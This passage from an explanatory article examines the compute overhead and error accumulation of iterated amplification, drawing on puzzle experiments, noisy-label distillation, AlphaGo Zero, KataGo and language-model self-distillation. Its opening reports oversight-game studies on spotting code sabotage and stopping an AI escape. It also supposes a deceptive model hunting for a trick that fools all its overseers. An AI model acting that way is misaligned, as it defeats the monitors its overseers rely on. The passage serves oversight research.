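When the overseer's advantage is small, two stages are best, but the result is still poor. When it is large, six stages are best, and adding a few more does little harm. In both cases the chance of success eventually falls towards zero as the number of stages grows, because each stage carries a small risk however small the gap. So very small improvements per round aren't automatically safe in iterated amplification, apart from the computation they take.

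To find realistic values, Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games against each other. They then calculated how often nested oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points with the best number of stages:

| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
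| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of stages rose as the gap grew. In Backdoor Code, two stages were best for some gaps, but one was best for large gaps, because stronger models improved faster at sabotage than at detection.

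These percentages are rough extrapolations. The experiments covered single stages, with models instructed to act deceptively, and the formula multiplies the results as if the stages were independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real stages may depend on one another in ways that make errors better or worse. They also include no step that restores reliability between stages.

Having three independent overseers vote at each stage would raise the two-stage result from 90% to 98% in the favourable case, but lower it from 18% to 15% in the unfavourable case. Each overseer in the unfavourable case loses more often than it wins, so the majority loses even more often. A model trying to escape detection would also search for a trick that fools all three overseers.

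## Controlled experiments with iterated amplification

In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei trained a network on each of five puzzles by iterated amplification and compared the results with supervised learning from correct answers. Most measurements of the overhead factor come from these runs.

### Five puzzles and a program in place of the expert

A hand-written program played the expert in place of a person. It split every question by a fixed rule, and a second network learned to imitate it. OpenAI explained that using a real person would have introduced complications, and put that off until later. Four of the puzzles appear as examples above. In the fifth, 64 points form eight separate trees, and one point in each tree has a label. Given another point, the model has to name the label in that point's tree.

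| Puzzle | What the model sees | How the program splits a question | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card shuffling | One shuffle of up to 64 cards | Halve the number of shuffles | 7,000 |
| Definitions | Up to 64 variables, each a number or a function of two earlier ones | Evaluate the two earlier variables | 6,000 |
| Sums | A table of 64 cells | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1 | 10,000 |
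| Labelled trees | Up to 64 points | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for the label from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest route | Up to 64 points with one-way connections | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The program could also look up single facts, such as where one shuffle sends a card or whether two points are connected. These lookups were always correct, so no error could start at the bottom of a tree. The program also caught some of the model's mistakes higher up. In the shortest-route puzzle, for example, it answered with a question mark instead of a distance if the model proposed a first step that wasn't connected to the starting point. A person judging a transit plan can make some checks of this kind, but they are rarely as conclusive.

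The network had nine main layers and, by a rough count, 28 million weights. Training began with puzzles of size 8 (a shuffle of 8 cards, for example) and worked up to size 64. Supervised learning also worked up from small puzzles, because otherwise it couldn't learn in a reasonable time, even from correct answers.

### What amplification cost

Christiano and colleagues report that amplification learned all five puzzles with "at worst a modest slowdown", meaning it needed somewhat more training steps. Each question also took about twice as much computation, because producing an answer took about as long as all the training on it.

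The two effects multiply. If amplification needed 25% more steps, the overhead factor would be 2.5, and if it needed 50% more, the factor would be 3. A separate machine produced the answers while the model trained, so the doubling didn't lengthen the runs, but it still added to the total computation.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The expert program answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per puzzle, at least 400 times fewer, because it only had to teach how to split a question and combine the results, and those rules are much simpler than the puzzles. This reduces the expert's work but doesn't lower the overhead factor, because the overseer still had to generate a target for every training question. A run had 100,000 to 200,000 batches, each with 50 shuffles or maps and, by the end, 64 or 128 questions about each one. With each answer used ten times, the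 overseer would have generated between 30 and 130 million answers if every batch had been full-sized.

Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more demonstrations, since imitating a human expert might require a high-quality language model. This was a serious obstacle in 2018, but developers now have such models before amplification begins, so the requirement is probably easier to meet.

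The tenfold speedup from reading each shuffle or map only once may not apply to every task. Reading the background once would help when the overseer asks many small questions about a hundred-page design document, but much less when the questions are unrelated and each has its own background.

### How the model climbed the levels

On the shuffling puzzle, the overseer's accuracy is ahead of the model's at every level. The overseer quickly approaches 100% on questions with two or three shuffles, and the model follows. The same then happens for four to seven shuffles, and so on up to 63.

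The model trails because it is still learning to imitate the overseer, and the overseer's accuracy depends on the model's answers one level down. Suppose the model correctly answers 95% of the questions about two or three shuffles. The overseer needs two such answers for a question about four to seven shuffles, so it will be right about 90% of the time if the model's mistakes are independent.

If the developer stopped training the bottom level at that point, even perfect imitation afterwards would give accuracies of 90%, 81%, 66% and 44% on the four levels above. In the actual runs, the model kept practising the easy questions while it learned the hard ones. When it reaches 99.9% on the bottom level, the overseer's accuracy on the next level rises to 99.8%, and since the model drops each answer after about ten uses, good targets soon replace the bad ones. This is an advantage of continuous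 training over separate rounds, in which a finished model passes on its errors.

The curves also have a sawtooth shape, which comes from the curriculum and not from amplification. Whenever the model correctly predicted at least 85% of the overseer's answers (leaving out the question marks), the puzzles got larger, and accuracy dropped until the model adjusted. Half of the training puzzles had the new size and the rest were mostly smaller. To compare the two methods fairly, Christiano and colleagues used a fixed set of test puzzles, a third at size 8, a third at size 64 and the rest in between.

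The 85% rule measures agreement with the overseer, so a developer could use it for a task that has no known answers. But it does not protect against an overseer that is consistently wrong. A model that had learned to repeat the overseer's bad estimate of construction costs would move on to harder questions as quickly as one that had learned an accurate estimate.

### A factor measured at one depth

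The doubling is weak evidence about how the cost grows with the depth of the tree, because the depth hardly varied. The questions went up to 63 shuffles with both 8 cards and 64, and a sum never had more than six wildcards. The curriculum changed how much the model had to read, but it added no levels to the tree in these two puzzles.

The trees were also so small that distillation could save little computation. A question about 63 shuffles expands into 31 questions for the expert, each with at most three subquestions and a final answer, so an imitator of the expert could work through the tree in about 124 calls. If the model used the answer ten times in training, training without distillation would take about five times as much computation as supervised learning, compared with roughly twice as much with distillation. The grand total in the sums puzzle takes 63 questions, and the last of 64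 definitions takes about 27 on average. These trees are all far smaller than the million-question trees for which people want the method.

Unlike in the other puzzles, the overseer in the shortest-route puzzle asks the model the same question again, so the full tree of questions never ends, and producing the training answers requires a model that improves during training. Amplification learned this puzzle too, which is good evidence that the bootstrapping works, but not that the compute it needs stays low.

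A more informative test would keep the 64 cards and raise the number of shuffles from 63 to 1,048,575, which deepens the tree from 5 levels to 19. The claim of a constant multiple would be supported if the factor stayed near two, but a rise towards eight would mean that the cost grows in proportion to the number of levels.

The comparison may favor amplification more than it would on other tasks, because the ordinary learner followed the same curriculum from small puzzles to large ones. On a task that an ordinary learner can learn in any order, amplification would still have to learn each level in turn, so only amplification would be delayed.

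The puzzles also split cleanly into smaller questions. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a network could learn to imitate messy splits. They trained a new model for every puzzle, and in most puzzles the model saw only one or two kinds of smaller question, so the experiments didn't test what happens when one model has to cover interest rates, waiting times and noise. They also didn't use reinforcement learning, which they suspect many important applications would need.

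### An overseer that sometimes fails

The expert program never made a mistake of its own. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, independent researcher Richard Möhn planned to modify the 2018 code so that the overseer sometimes failed, measure how often the trained model failed as a result, and repeat the experiment with reinforcement learning. Christiano funded the work. If distillation removed the failures by itself, developers might be able to leave out the votes in Christiano's reliability amplification and the calls they require.

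In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* (2020), Möhn reported the encouraging result that the model learned to be more reliable than its overseer. In the 2018 curves, the model had always trailed the overseer at the same level. The two findings are compatible if the overseers' errors had different sources. In 2018 the overseer was wrong because the model hadn't finished learning, whereas Möhn added failures that the model didn't have to copy.

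Möhn kept the test very small, with a tiny network and easy puzzles, so that he could run everything on his own machine and find his mistakes quickly. He warned that this approach "doesn't yield many insights". His other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of errors he had made. When he left AI alignment research later in 2020, the reinforcement-learning version was still at the planning stage. His result shows that a model can become more reliable than its overseer in at least one setting, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many failures distillation would remove over twenty levels.

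### Why a student can be more reliable than its teacher

A larger experiment from outside the amplification literature shows how this can happen. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes after corrupting 20% of the training labels, for example by labelling a cat "dog". The networks learned these errors along with the classes and labelled 81.3% of new photographs correctly.

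Kaplun and colleagues then had these networks label photographs from a separate collection of five million, and trained students on the labels.

| What classified the test photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One noisy teacher | 81.3% |
| Ten noisy teachers voting | 87.8% |
| Student of one teacher | 86.8% |
| Student of ten teachers, a random one labelling each photograph | 90.0% |
| Student of ten teachers voting on each photograph | 90.2% |
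| Student of ten teachers trained on clean labels | 93.4% |

If a teacher mislabels one in five cats as dogs, a student that sees many cats still does best to learn "cat", because four in five of the labels are correct. This holds provided that the student can't predict which cats the teacher will mislabel. The student of a single teacher is the closest match to distillation in iterated amplification, and it removed more than a quarter of its teacher's errors without any voting.

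Using a randomly chosen teacher takes one call per label, where a vote takes ten, and the student came out only 0.2 points worse. In theory the saving should disappear, because single labels are noisier and the student needs more of them, but there was little sign of that in this experiment. The ten teachers still have to be trained, which may take more computation than the calls. An overseer that consulted a randomly chosen model for each question, instead of polling several, might get much of the benefit of a vote with one call.

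If the overseer is careless, fresh answers might also be worth the extra calls, because a model trained repeatedly on the same answers can memorise individual mistakes.

Averaging works only if, for every kind of photograph, the right label is more common than any wrong one. Kaplun and colleagues define the *margin*, γ, as the probability of the right label minus that of the most common wrong one. For questions with two possible answers, they prove that a vote gets the error below ε if there are at least 16 log(3/ε)/γ² suitably trained teachers. If the teachers are wrong 20% of the time, γ is 0.6, and 254 teachers are enough to get the error below 1%. If they are wrong 45% of the time, γ is 0.1, and the guarantee requires more than 9,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and ten teachers helped a lot in practice, but the number needed does rise steeply as the teachers' error rate approaches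 one half.

*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) finds a similar limit for a single student in a simple mathematical model. When few labels are wrong, the student corrects them by averaging over similar examples. When the fraction of wrong labels exceeds a threshold somewhat below one half, the student is no more accurate than the labels it learned from. A modified student that goes further than its teacher's predictions in the direction of the correction can still recover every right answer, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

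Failures that an experimenter injects at random are the favourable case, because more training data can average them out, which it can't do for systematic mistakes. If teachers labelled every black cat a dog, a student would learn that black cats are dogs, however many photographs it saw. Many mistakes in a question tree are systematic in this way. A model that puts interest rates at 2% when they are 6% will give the same wrong answer each time the overseer asks, and every comparison of costs will lean towards the more expensive project.

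Combining several models helps if they make different mistakes. Kaplun and colleagues found that teachers trained on overlapping data, or even on the same data from different random starting points, worked better in practice than teachers trained on entirely separate data. This is encouraging for a developer who can't collect new data for every model. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that language models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, the later rounds, which need the most accurate overseers, would benefit least from combining models.

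The photograph results allow a very rough estimate of how errors would accumulate in a question tree. The teachers were wrong 18.7% of the time, and the students of clean teachers 6.6%, so label noise accounts for about 12 points of error. The student of ten random teachers inherited 3.4 of those points, or 28%, and the student of one teacher inherited 55%. If every question depends on two subanswers, amplification can double the inherited error. Distillation would then leave 56% of the earlier level with ten teachers, so errors would shrink, and 109% with one, so they would slowly grow. With ten subquestions, errors would grow in both cases. So distillation alone may keep errors stable in a narrow tree, but a wide one also needs votes or checks, even when the errors are as random as in this experiment.

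Averaging may not be the whole explanation either. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) examines a method in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher scores every word. Students improved about equally whether they trained on all the answers, only on those with noisy scores, or only on those without. This suggests that some of the improvement didn't come from matching the teacher. Noise would then matter less, but the result would raise a concern for iterated amplification, where the model is supposed to acquire abilities that only the overseer has.

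### Larger tests that people proposed

In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) described three experiments that would have gone well beyond the five puzzles. At the time, they knew of only one paper that had implemented iterated amplification, the one from 2018.

The researchers' first project would train a single model on school mathematics problems in ordinary English, such as finding a derivative or the probability of drawing certain letters from a bag. This would test amplification on mixed kinds of subquestion. As a baseline, a network of 30 million weights, about the size of the 2018 model, had been trained by supervised learning and scored 76% on problems like those in its training set and 50% on larger ones. The aim was to see whether amplification could come close to that performance with far fewer correct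 answers to train on, and how well it tolerated noise.

The second project would train a model on the internal steps of computer programs and try to compress a long computation into one call. Evans and colleagues expected this to be hard because errors tend to be larger on inputs unlike those in training, and these errors would do damage both during the rounds and afterwards. They also wrote that a small, simple network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even when trained on correct answers, and that an exponential tree can't in general be distilled into one call. They still thought the project was worth trying because an approximation can be very useful.

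The third project is the most relevant to training cost. The system would use amplification only where the model had low confidence in its answer, much as in Shah's scheme. During training, it could skip the overseer on any class of questions that the model already answered perfectly. If only a tenth of the questions in a round needed the overseer, the calls per round would fall by nine tenths. But this works only if the model can detect its own mistakes, since a confident error would never reach the overseer.

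Evans and colleagues weren't working on any of these projects and invited others to take them up. Readers of the accompanying forum post, *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, said they would welcome a follow-up, but nobody in the discussion reported a result.

Ought's researchers later studied decomposition with real language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), they built question-answering programs out of many model calls, inspected where the programs failed and refined the steps. On questions about research papers, their best program was right 69% of the time, compared with 38% for one that picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. This is evidence for the amplification half of the method on a realistic task. The study involved no distillation, so it provides no estimate of the overhead factor. The researchers also noted that nearly all such decompositions remained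 fairly simple, even when they used hundreds of calls.

OpenAI also announced in 2018 that it was scaling up the method to more realistic problems. Since then, there has been no known replication of the five-puzzle experiments, and no known larger test that compares amplification with supervised learning on the same task. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) still cites the original paper for iterated amplification, but the earlier experiments it reviews are all about debate. The software can't have been the obstacle, because Christiano released the code, and in *Usable implementation of IDA available* Möhn offered a documented version, based on changes by Saunders, that needs almost no setup.

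## Game-playing systems trained by search and distillation

Board-game programs have used the loop of search and imitation that Christiano compared to amplification, on much harder problems than the five puzzles. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this loop *Expert Iteration* and applied it to Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and then extended it to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

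### The loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero's training. It works roughly like this:

1. The network reads a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position in one pass, and the program updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Better-looking moves get more simulations.
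3. The program plays a move that received many simulations and continues until the game ends. The rules determine the winner.
4. For each position, the network learns to predict how the search divided its simulations among the moves, and who won the game.
5. The new network takes over the search if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the old one.

The search corresponds to the amplified overseer, and step 4 is the distillation.

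Anthony and colleagues ran this loop on the game Hex. They began with a search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move, and they trained a network on 400,000 of its moves. With a single pass per move, the network played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the network guided the search, the guided version won 97% of its games against the unguided one. Later in training, networks playing without search comfortably beat the full searches of earlier rounds.

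The network didn't have to copy the search exactly, and after the first 100,000 moves it still chose a different move from the search nearly half the time. Anthony and colleagues compared two networks that differed from the search almost equally often, and one was 50 Elo points stronger. The stronger network had learned how the search divided its simulations among moves, while the weaker one had learned only which move the search chose. Training on the division of simulations penalises a network less for confusing two moves that are nearly equally good. Counting the answers on which student and teacher differ can therefore exaggerate what distillation loses.

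The main difference from iterated amplification is that every game ends with a true result. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, the program will head for such positions and lose more often than predicted, and the next network will learn a lower estimate. The 55% test also depends on games having a winner. The rules also determine exactly which position follows each move, so nobody has to work out how to split a question.

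Silver and colleagues describe their method as a form of approximate policy iteration, but Go has no discount factor, so the proven bounds for discounted rewards don't explain the method's stability. Its use of actual game results is a more likely explanation.

### Search against training

Silver and colleagues published enough figures for a rough estimate of how AlphaGo Zero's computation divides between producing training data and learning from it.

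| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Positions, at 200 moves per game | 980 million | 5.8 billion |
| Search passes, at 1,600 per move | 1.6 trillion | 9.3 trillion |
| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Training passes, at three per position | 4.3 billion | 19 billion |
| Search passes per training pass | 365 | 487 |

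The average game length is an assumption. With 150 moves the ratio for the shorter run would be about 270, and with 250 it would be about 460. The estimate also assumes that the longer run, like the shorter one, used 1,600 simulations, and that every simulation takes one full pass, although a simulation that reaches the end of a game needs none. It leaves out the test games between old and new networks, which add about 6% to the search in the shorter run.

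Other systems divide their computation in a similar way. Anthony and colleagues report that Expert Iteration spends most of its running time generating expert moves. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), a study of AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, counts only the computation for self-play, because the training steps take much less.

A ratio in the hundreds is large, but it doesn't grow with the depth of the game. Even if each player considered only two moves at each turn, a complete tree of 200 moves would have about 10^60 endings. AlphaGo Zero can stop at 1,600 simulations because its network evaluates positions without searching all the moves that could follow. A game twice as long would need twice as many searches but would also supply twice as many training positions.

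The two runs provide a partial test of this. The longer run played six times as many games with a network about twice as deep, so it took roughly twelve times as much computation, but the ratio rose by only a third. It rose because the longer run used each position about 1.1 times in training instead of 1.5. AlphaZero then learned three games with one design. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), chess has about 10^47 possible positions and shogi about 10^71.

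AlphaGo Zero is much stronger evidence than the five puzzles that compute per round stays bounded, because its game trees are far too large to search in full. It generated its data in batches of 25,000 games, and each batch took about the same amount of search. There were about 196 batches in the shorter run and 1,160 in the longer one.

Depth may still affect how many rounds the program needs. A *ladder* in Go is a forced chase that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. One possible reason is that a ladder is a long chain in which every step depends on the next, like a question that the overseer can only break down one step at a time.

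The ratio of 365 also relies on a baseline that doesn't exist, in which perfect moves to learn from are available without any computation. Silver and colleagues did train a network of the same design on records of human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network never reached the same strength, so it can't serve as a baseline for calculating an overhead factor.

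Compared with reinforcement learning without search, the factor may even be below 1. Anthony and colleagues started Expert Iteration and REINFORCE, a method that makes the moves of winning games more likely, from the same Hex network. For the same number of network evaluations, Expert Iteration produced stronger players. But the benefit of search doesn't always justify its computation. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that ran about as fast as ordinary reinforcement learning and, without deep search, matched the Atari scores of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns how a game works instead of being given the rules.

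### What the network alone can do

Silver and colleagues tested the network from the longer run by having it play the move it rated most likely, without search. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

This gap overstates what distillation lost, because the network learned from searches that took about 0.4 seconds per move, which were weaker than the five-second searches it is compared with here. A rating of 3,055 is also high for a single pass through the network. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated only 89 points higher, and it used search on 176 processors.

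Still, the gap weakens the claim that a distilled model needs only one pass when it is used. The network alone was nearly 700 points below the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, so it still needs search to play superhuman Go. Training did make that search much smaller. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

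More training can replace the search that remains at play time. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and varied the amount of search at play time on the largest board. With ten times as much training computation, a network needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a minimum of a single pass through the network.

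At that rate, replacing a 64-position search with a single pass would take about 34 times as much training. This would save computation overall only if the searches over the program's lifetime would otherwise use more than about 34 times the computation of the original training run. They might use that much in a model that answers questions for millions of people, but not in one built for a few difficult decisions. Jones had expected search at play time to take much less computation than training, and was surprised that the exchange was so even. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

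### Larger boards

In Jones's experiments, the minimum total computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, even though he used a search of 64 positions on every board. From 3×3 to 9×9, the total rose by a factor of about 118,000.

Most of the growth seems to have come from network size. After preliminary runs, Jones set an upper limit on the training samples and network width for each board. The limit on samples rose only fivefold from the smallest board to the largest, while the limit on width rose from 2 neurons to 1,024. So each call took more computation, although the number of calls per answer stayed fixed.

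The increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of possible board arrangements. Black stones, white stones and empty cells can be arranged in about 20,000 ways on a 3×3 board and about 4 × 10^38 ways on a 9×9 board. But the increase is still exponential in the width of the board, so a developer can't assume that a harder task will need only a little more training.

This is consistent with a constant multiple, since a network learning from perfect moves might also have to be larger on a larger board. Jones didn't train such a network for comparison, so his results don't determine the overhead factor.

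### Reducing the computation

AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 years of processor time on Google's specialised chips. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) showed that his program KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, using about 1.4 years of processor time on graphics cards, compared with ELF's 74.

Wu also varied the amount of search. Learning which moves are good requires deep searches, but learning who is winning requires many finished games, because each game yields only one result. So KataGo ran a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest, and it trained only on the fully searched positions. After the first two days, a full search used 1,000 simulations and a quick one used 200.

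This didn't reduce the number of calls per training position. For every recorded position there were on average three quick turns, so each one took about 1,000 + 3 × 200 = 1,600 simulations, the same as in AlphaGo Zero. The savings came mostly from learning more from each game and using less computation per call. Wu removed the techniques one at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength:

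| Technique removed | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Predicting the score and who ends up owning each point | 1.65× |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× |
| Mixing full and quick searches | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then discounting them | 1.25× |

KataGo also started with a small network and moved to larger ones as training went on. By Wu's measure, a pass through the first network took about 1/24 as much computation as a pass through the last. The schedule of using smaller models in early rounds worked for KataGo.

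Several of these techniques would speed up supervised learning too, so they may leave the overhead factor where it was.

The benefit of predicting who owns each point is encouraging for iterated amplification, because it suggests that training on the parts of a question can help with the whole. Wu suggests that the result of a lost game doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas the ownership of each point does. But the final board gives the correct answer for every point without extra work, and there is no similar source of correct answers for the subquestions of a transit plan.

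Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of calls directly in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. They first showed why a small search can make a player worse. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the third one wins. Sampling moves with these probabilities wins 20% of the time. A search that examines only the two most probable moves always chooses a losing one, so a network that learns from this search gets worse.

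The solution is to draw the candidate moves at random, using the network's probabilities. The draw always includes the move the network would have played on its own. The search replaces that move only with one whose evaluation is at least as high, so if the evaluations are correct, the result is on average at least as good as the network's own play.

With this change, MuZero learned 9×9 Go reliably from two simulations per move, whereas the standard version failed to learn from 16 or fewer. If the model uses each answer once, reducing the calls from 1,600 to 2 lowers the overhead factor per example from 534 to 1.7. The real saving is probably smaller, because a network with a weaker teacher may need more games to reach the same strength. Danihelka and colleagues also used 800 simulations per move in testing, and 400 when training on full-size Go and chess. Even so, the loop can evidently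 work without hundreds of calls per answer.

### When the score isn't enough

The guarantee for small searches requires correct evaluations. In games, the actual results keep making the evaluations more accurate, but some errors remain. By 2022, KataGo's networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics card, about thirty times as long as Wu's original run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that opponents trained to exploit KataGo could still beat it. Game results can correct only mistakes that come up in play, and a program that mostly plays itself may rarely reach the positions that such an opponent exploits.

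An overseer with no results to learn from is in a worse position, because mistakes on ordinary questions can also go uncorrected. All of these programs learned from the results of finished games, so they can't show whether errors would stay under control without such results.

A closer test would train an AlphaZero-style program without training it on who won each game. The network would learn to predict the search's estimate, and actual results would affect training only when a simulation reached the end of a game. This resembles iterated amplification, where only the easiest answers don't depend on the model. Running the test on Hex boards of increasing size would show whether the program needs more training to make up for the missing results as games get longer.

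## Language models trained on their own slower reasoning

Language models allow a closer test of the original proposal than board games do, because the models answer questions in ordinary language and often no final score exists to correct them. The amplified overseer in these experiments is usually the model itself working more slowly, for example by writing out its reasoning, answering several times or splitting a question into parts. Some researchers have distilled such a procedure once, and others have repeated the cycle for dozens of rounds.

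### What survives a single distillation

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) used Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023. "System 1" means the model answers at once, and "System 2" means any method in which it writes intermediate text first. The researchers ran a System 2 method on questions without known answers. In most cases they kept only answers that stayed the same when they repeated the run or changed the order of the options. They then discarded the reasoning and trained the same model to give the final answer directly, so each experiment amounts to one round of amplification and distillation.

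| Task | Slow method | Direct answer | Slow answer | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of some words | Rephrase the question first | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Say which way up a coin lies after several people may have flipped it | Rephrase the question first | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer a trivia question that includes a misleading opinion | Rewrite the question without the opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
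| Pick the better of two replies (agreement with people) | Judge each criterion separately, then average | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Solve school mathematics problems | Reason step by step | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The distilled model kept about 93% of the slow method's gain on the coin task, and it did better than its teacher on three other tasks.

The judging task most resembles the transit example. The slow method lists the criteria that matter for a request, scores the two replies on each one, and combines the scores. It uses about 2,100 tokens per verdict, while the distilled model uses four. The distilled judge was also more consistent. Swapping the order of the replies changed its verdict in 12% of cases, compared with 30% for the slow method.

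Filtering explains part of the improvement over the teacher. On the last-letters task, the distilled model scored 98% with the filter and 87.5% without it. When the researchers trained the model on its own direct answers, selected with the same filter, accuracy rose from 30% to 69.5%. So more than half of the 68-point gain from 30% to 98% needed no slow reasoning.

The overhead factor can be roughly estimated from the judging experiment's figures. The slow judge assessed 19,672 pairs of replies twice, once in each order. If it wrote as much per pair as it did on the test pairs, it generated 83 million tokens. Training used 600 batches of about 131,000 tokens, or 236 million token passes at three passes per token. Generating the judgments therefore raises total computation by a factor of about 1.35, compared with training on correct verdicts that take no computation to obtain. The true figure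 is higher, because the slow judge also has to read the replies again for each criterion and because generating a token takes longer than reading one.

Distillation failed on school mathematics, where the model scored 7%, and the labels can't have been the main reason. The researchers took a vote of ten step-by-step solutions for each question, and 57% of the targets were right, so a model that had learned to match its teacher would have scored far higher. The voting added little computation, a factor of about 1.04 by the same count. A more plausible explanation for the failure is that the slow method spreads its arithmetic over about 270 tokens, and the model couldn't do the same work in the few passes that produce a short answer. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* mentions an alternative that removes the written steps gradually, which works much better but still doesn't match writing them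 out.

Newer models can do more in a single pass, so they could probably distil some problems that Llama 2 could not. A developer can also let the finished model keep writing out its steps, but then the claim that amplification adds no computation at use no longer holds, because the written reasoning here took about 15 times as many tokens as the direct answer.

### When a teacher is worth its computation

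Even when distillation works, it doesn't always save training computation. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. Some learned directly from text, and others learned to match a teacher's predictions about text. The total computation has three parts:

student's training + running the teacher on the student's data + teacher's training.

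If teacher and student have the same size and read the same amount of text, then training the teacher, running it on the text and training the student take computation in the ratio 3 : 1 : 3. Distillation therefore takes 1.33 times as much computation as training the student on the text alone if the teacher already exists, and 2.33 times as much if the teacher has to be trained first. The 1.33 follows from the earlier formula, 1 + k/(3E), with one call per example and one use of each.

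Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation gives a better student than direct training for the same computation only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. If the budget must also cover the teacher's training and the teacher is used for only one student, direct training always gives a better student.

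This finding matters for iterated amplification because the method has to create a teacher in every round. It counts most heavily against the schedule that trains a fresh model from scratch each round and then uses it only to teach the next one. In continuous training, the teacher consists of copies of the student, so it needs no separate training. The finding also applies less directly because the comparison assumes that good training text is available, while iterated amplification is meant for tasks where correct answers are not.

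Busbridge and colleagues also observed a *capacity gap*. A better teacher improves the student up to a point, beyond which the teacher is too hard to imitate and the student gets worse. The gap is in how much each model can learn, which depends only partly on size. This may limit how many levels of a question tree one round can usefully cover. An overseer that splits questions through five levels is much further ahead of the model than one that splits them through one, and the model may learn less from it. The experiments used single models as teachers, though, so they don't show how far ahead a committee could be before the student gets worse.

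Their estimates of the best way to divide a very large compute budget are more encouraging. For students of up to about 3 billion weights, the best split uses about as much compute to run the teacher as to train the student, and much less to train the teacher. For students above 10 billion weights, it divides the compute about equally among all three. The total is then two to three times the compute used to train the student, about the range Christiano and colleagues found with their puzzles.

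### Dozens of rounds on harder and harder problems

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment with many rounds, in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They first trained a small language model, with 14 million weights, on easy problems with correct answers. In each later round, the model answered problems slightly harder than any it had seen, then trained on its own answers. Half of the training examples came from the newest set and the rest from all the earlier ones.

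| Task | Correct answers given for | Increase per round | Training steps per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 1–16 digits | 1 digit | 1,500 | Nearly perfect up to 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1–10 characters | 1 character | 500 | Perfect beyond 120 characters |
| Addition, first digit first | 1–10 digits | 1 digit | 3,000 | Over 98% up to 70 digits |
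| Shortest path through a maze | 1–9 moves | 1 move | 5,000 | Up to 30 moves |
| Nine-move path through a larger maze | 10–30 points | 3 points | 4,000 | Learned larger mazes |

Training on multiplication began with numbers of up to five digits, and each round added a digit to one of the two numbers. By round 31 the model could multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly.

The two kinds of addition differ because of carrying. A model that writes the last digit first needs only two digits and a carry for each step, while a model that writes the first digit first has to work out whether a carry will reach that digit from the far end of the sum.

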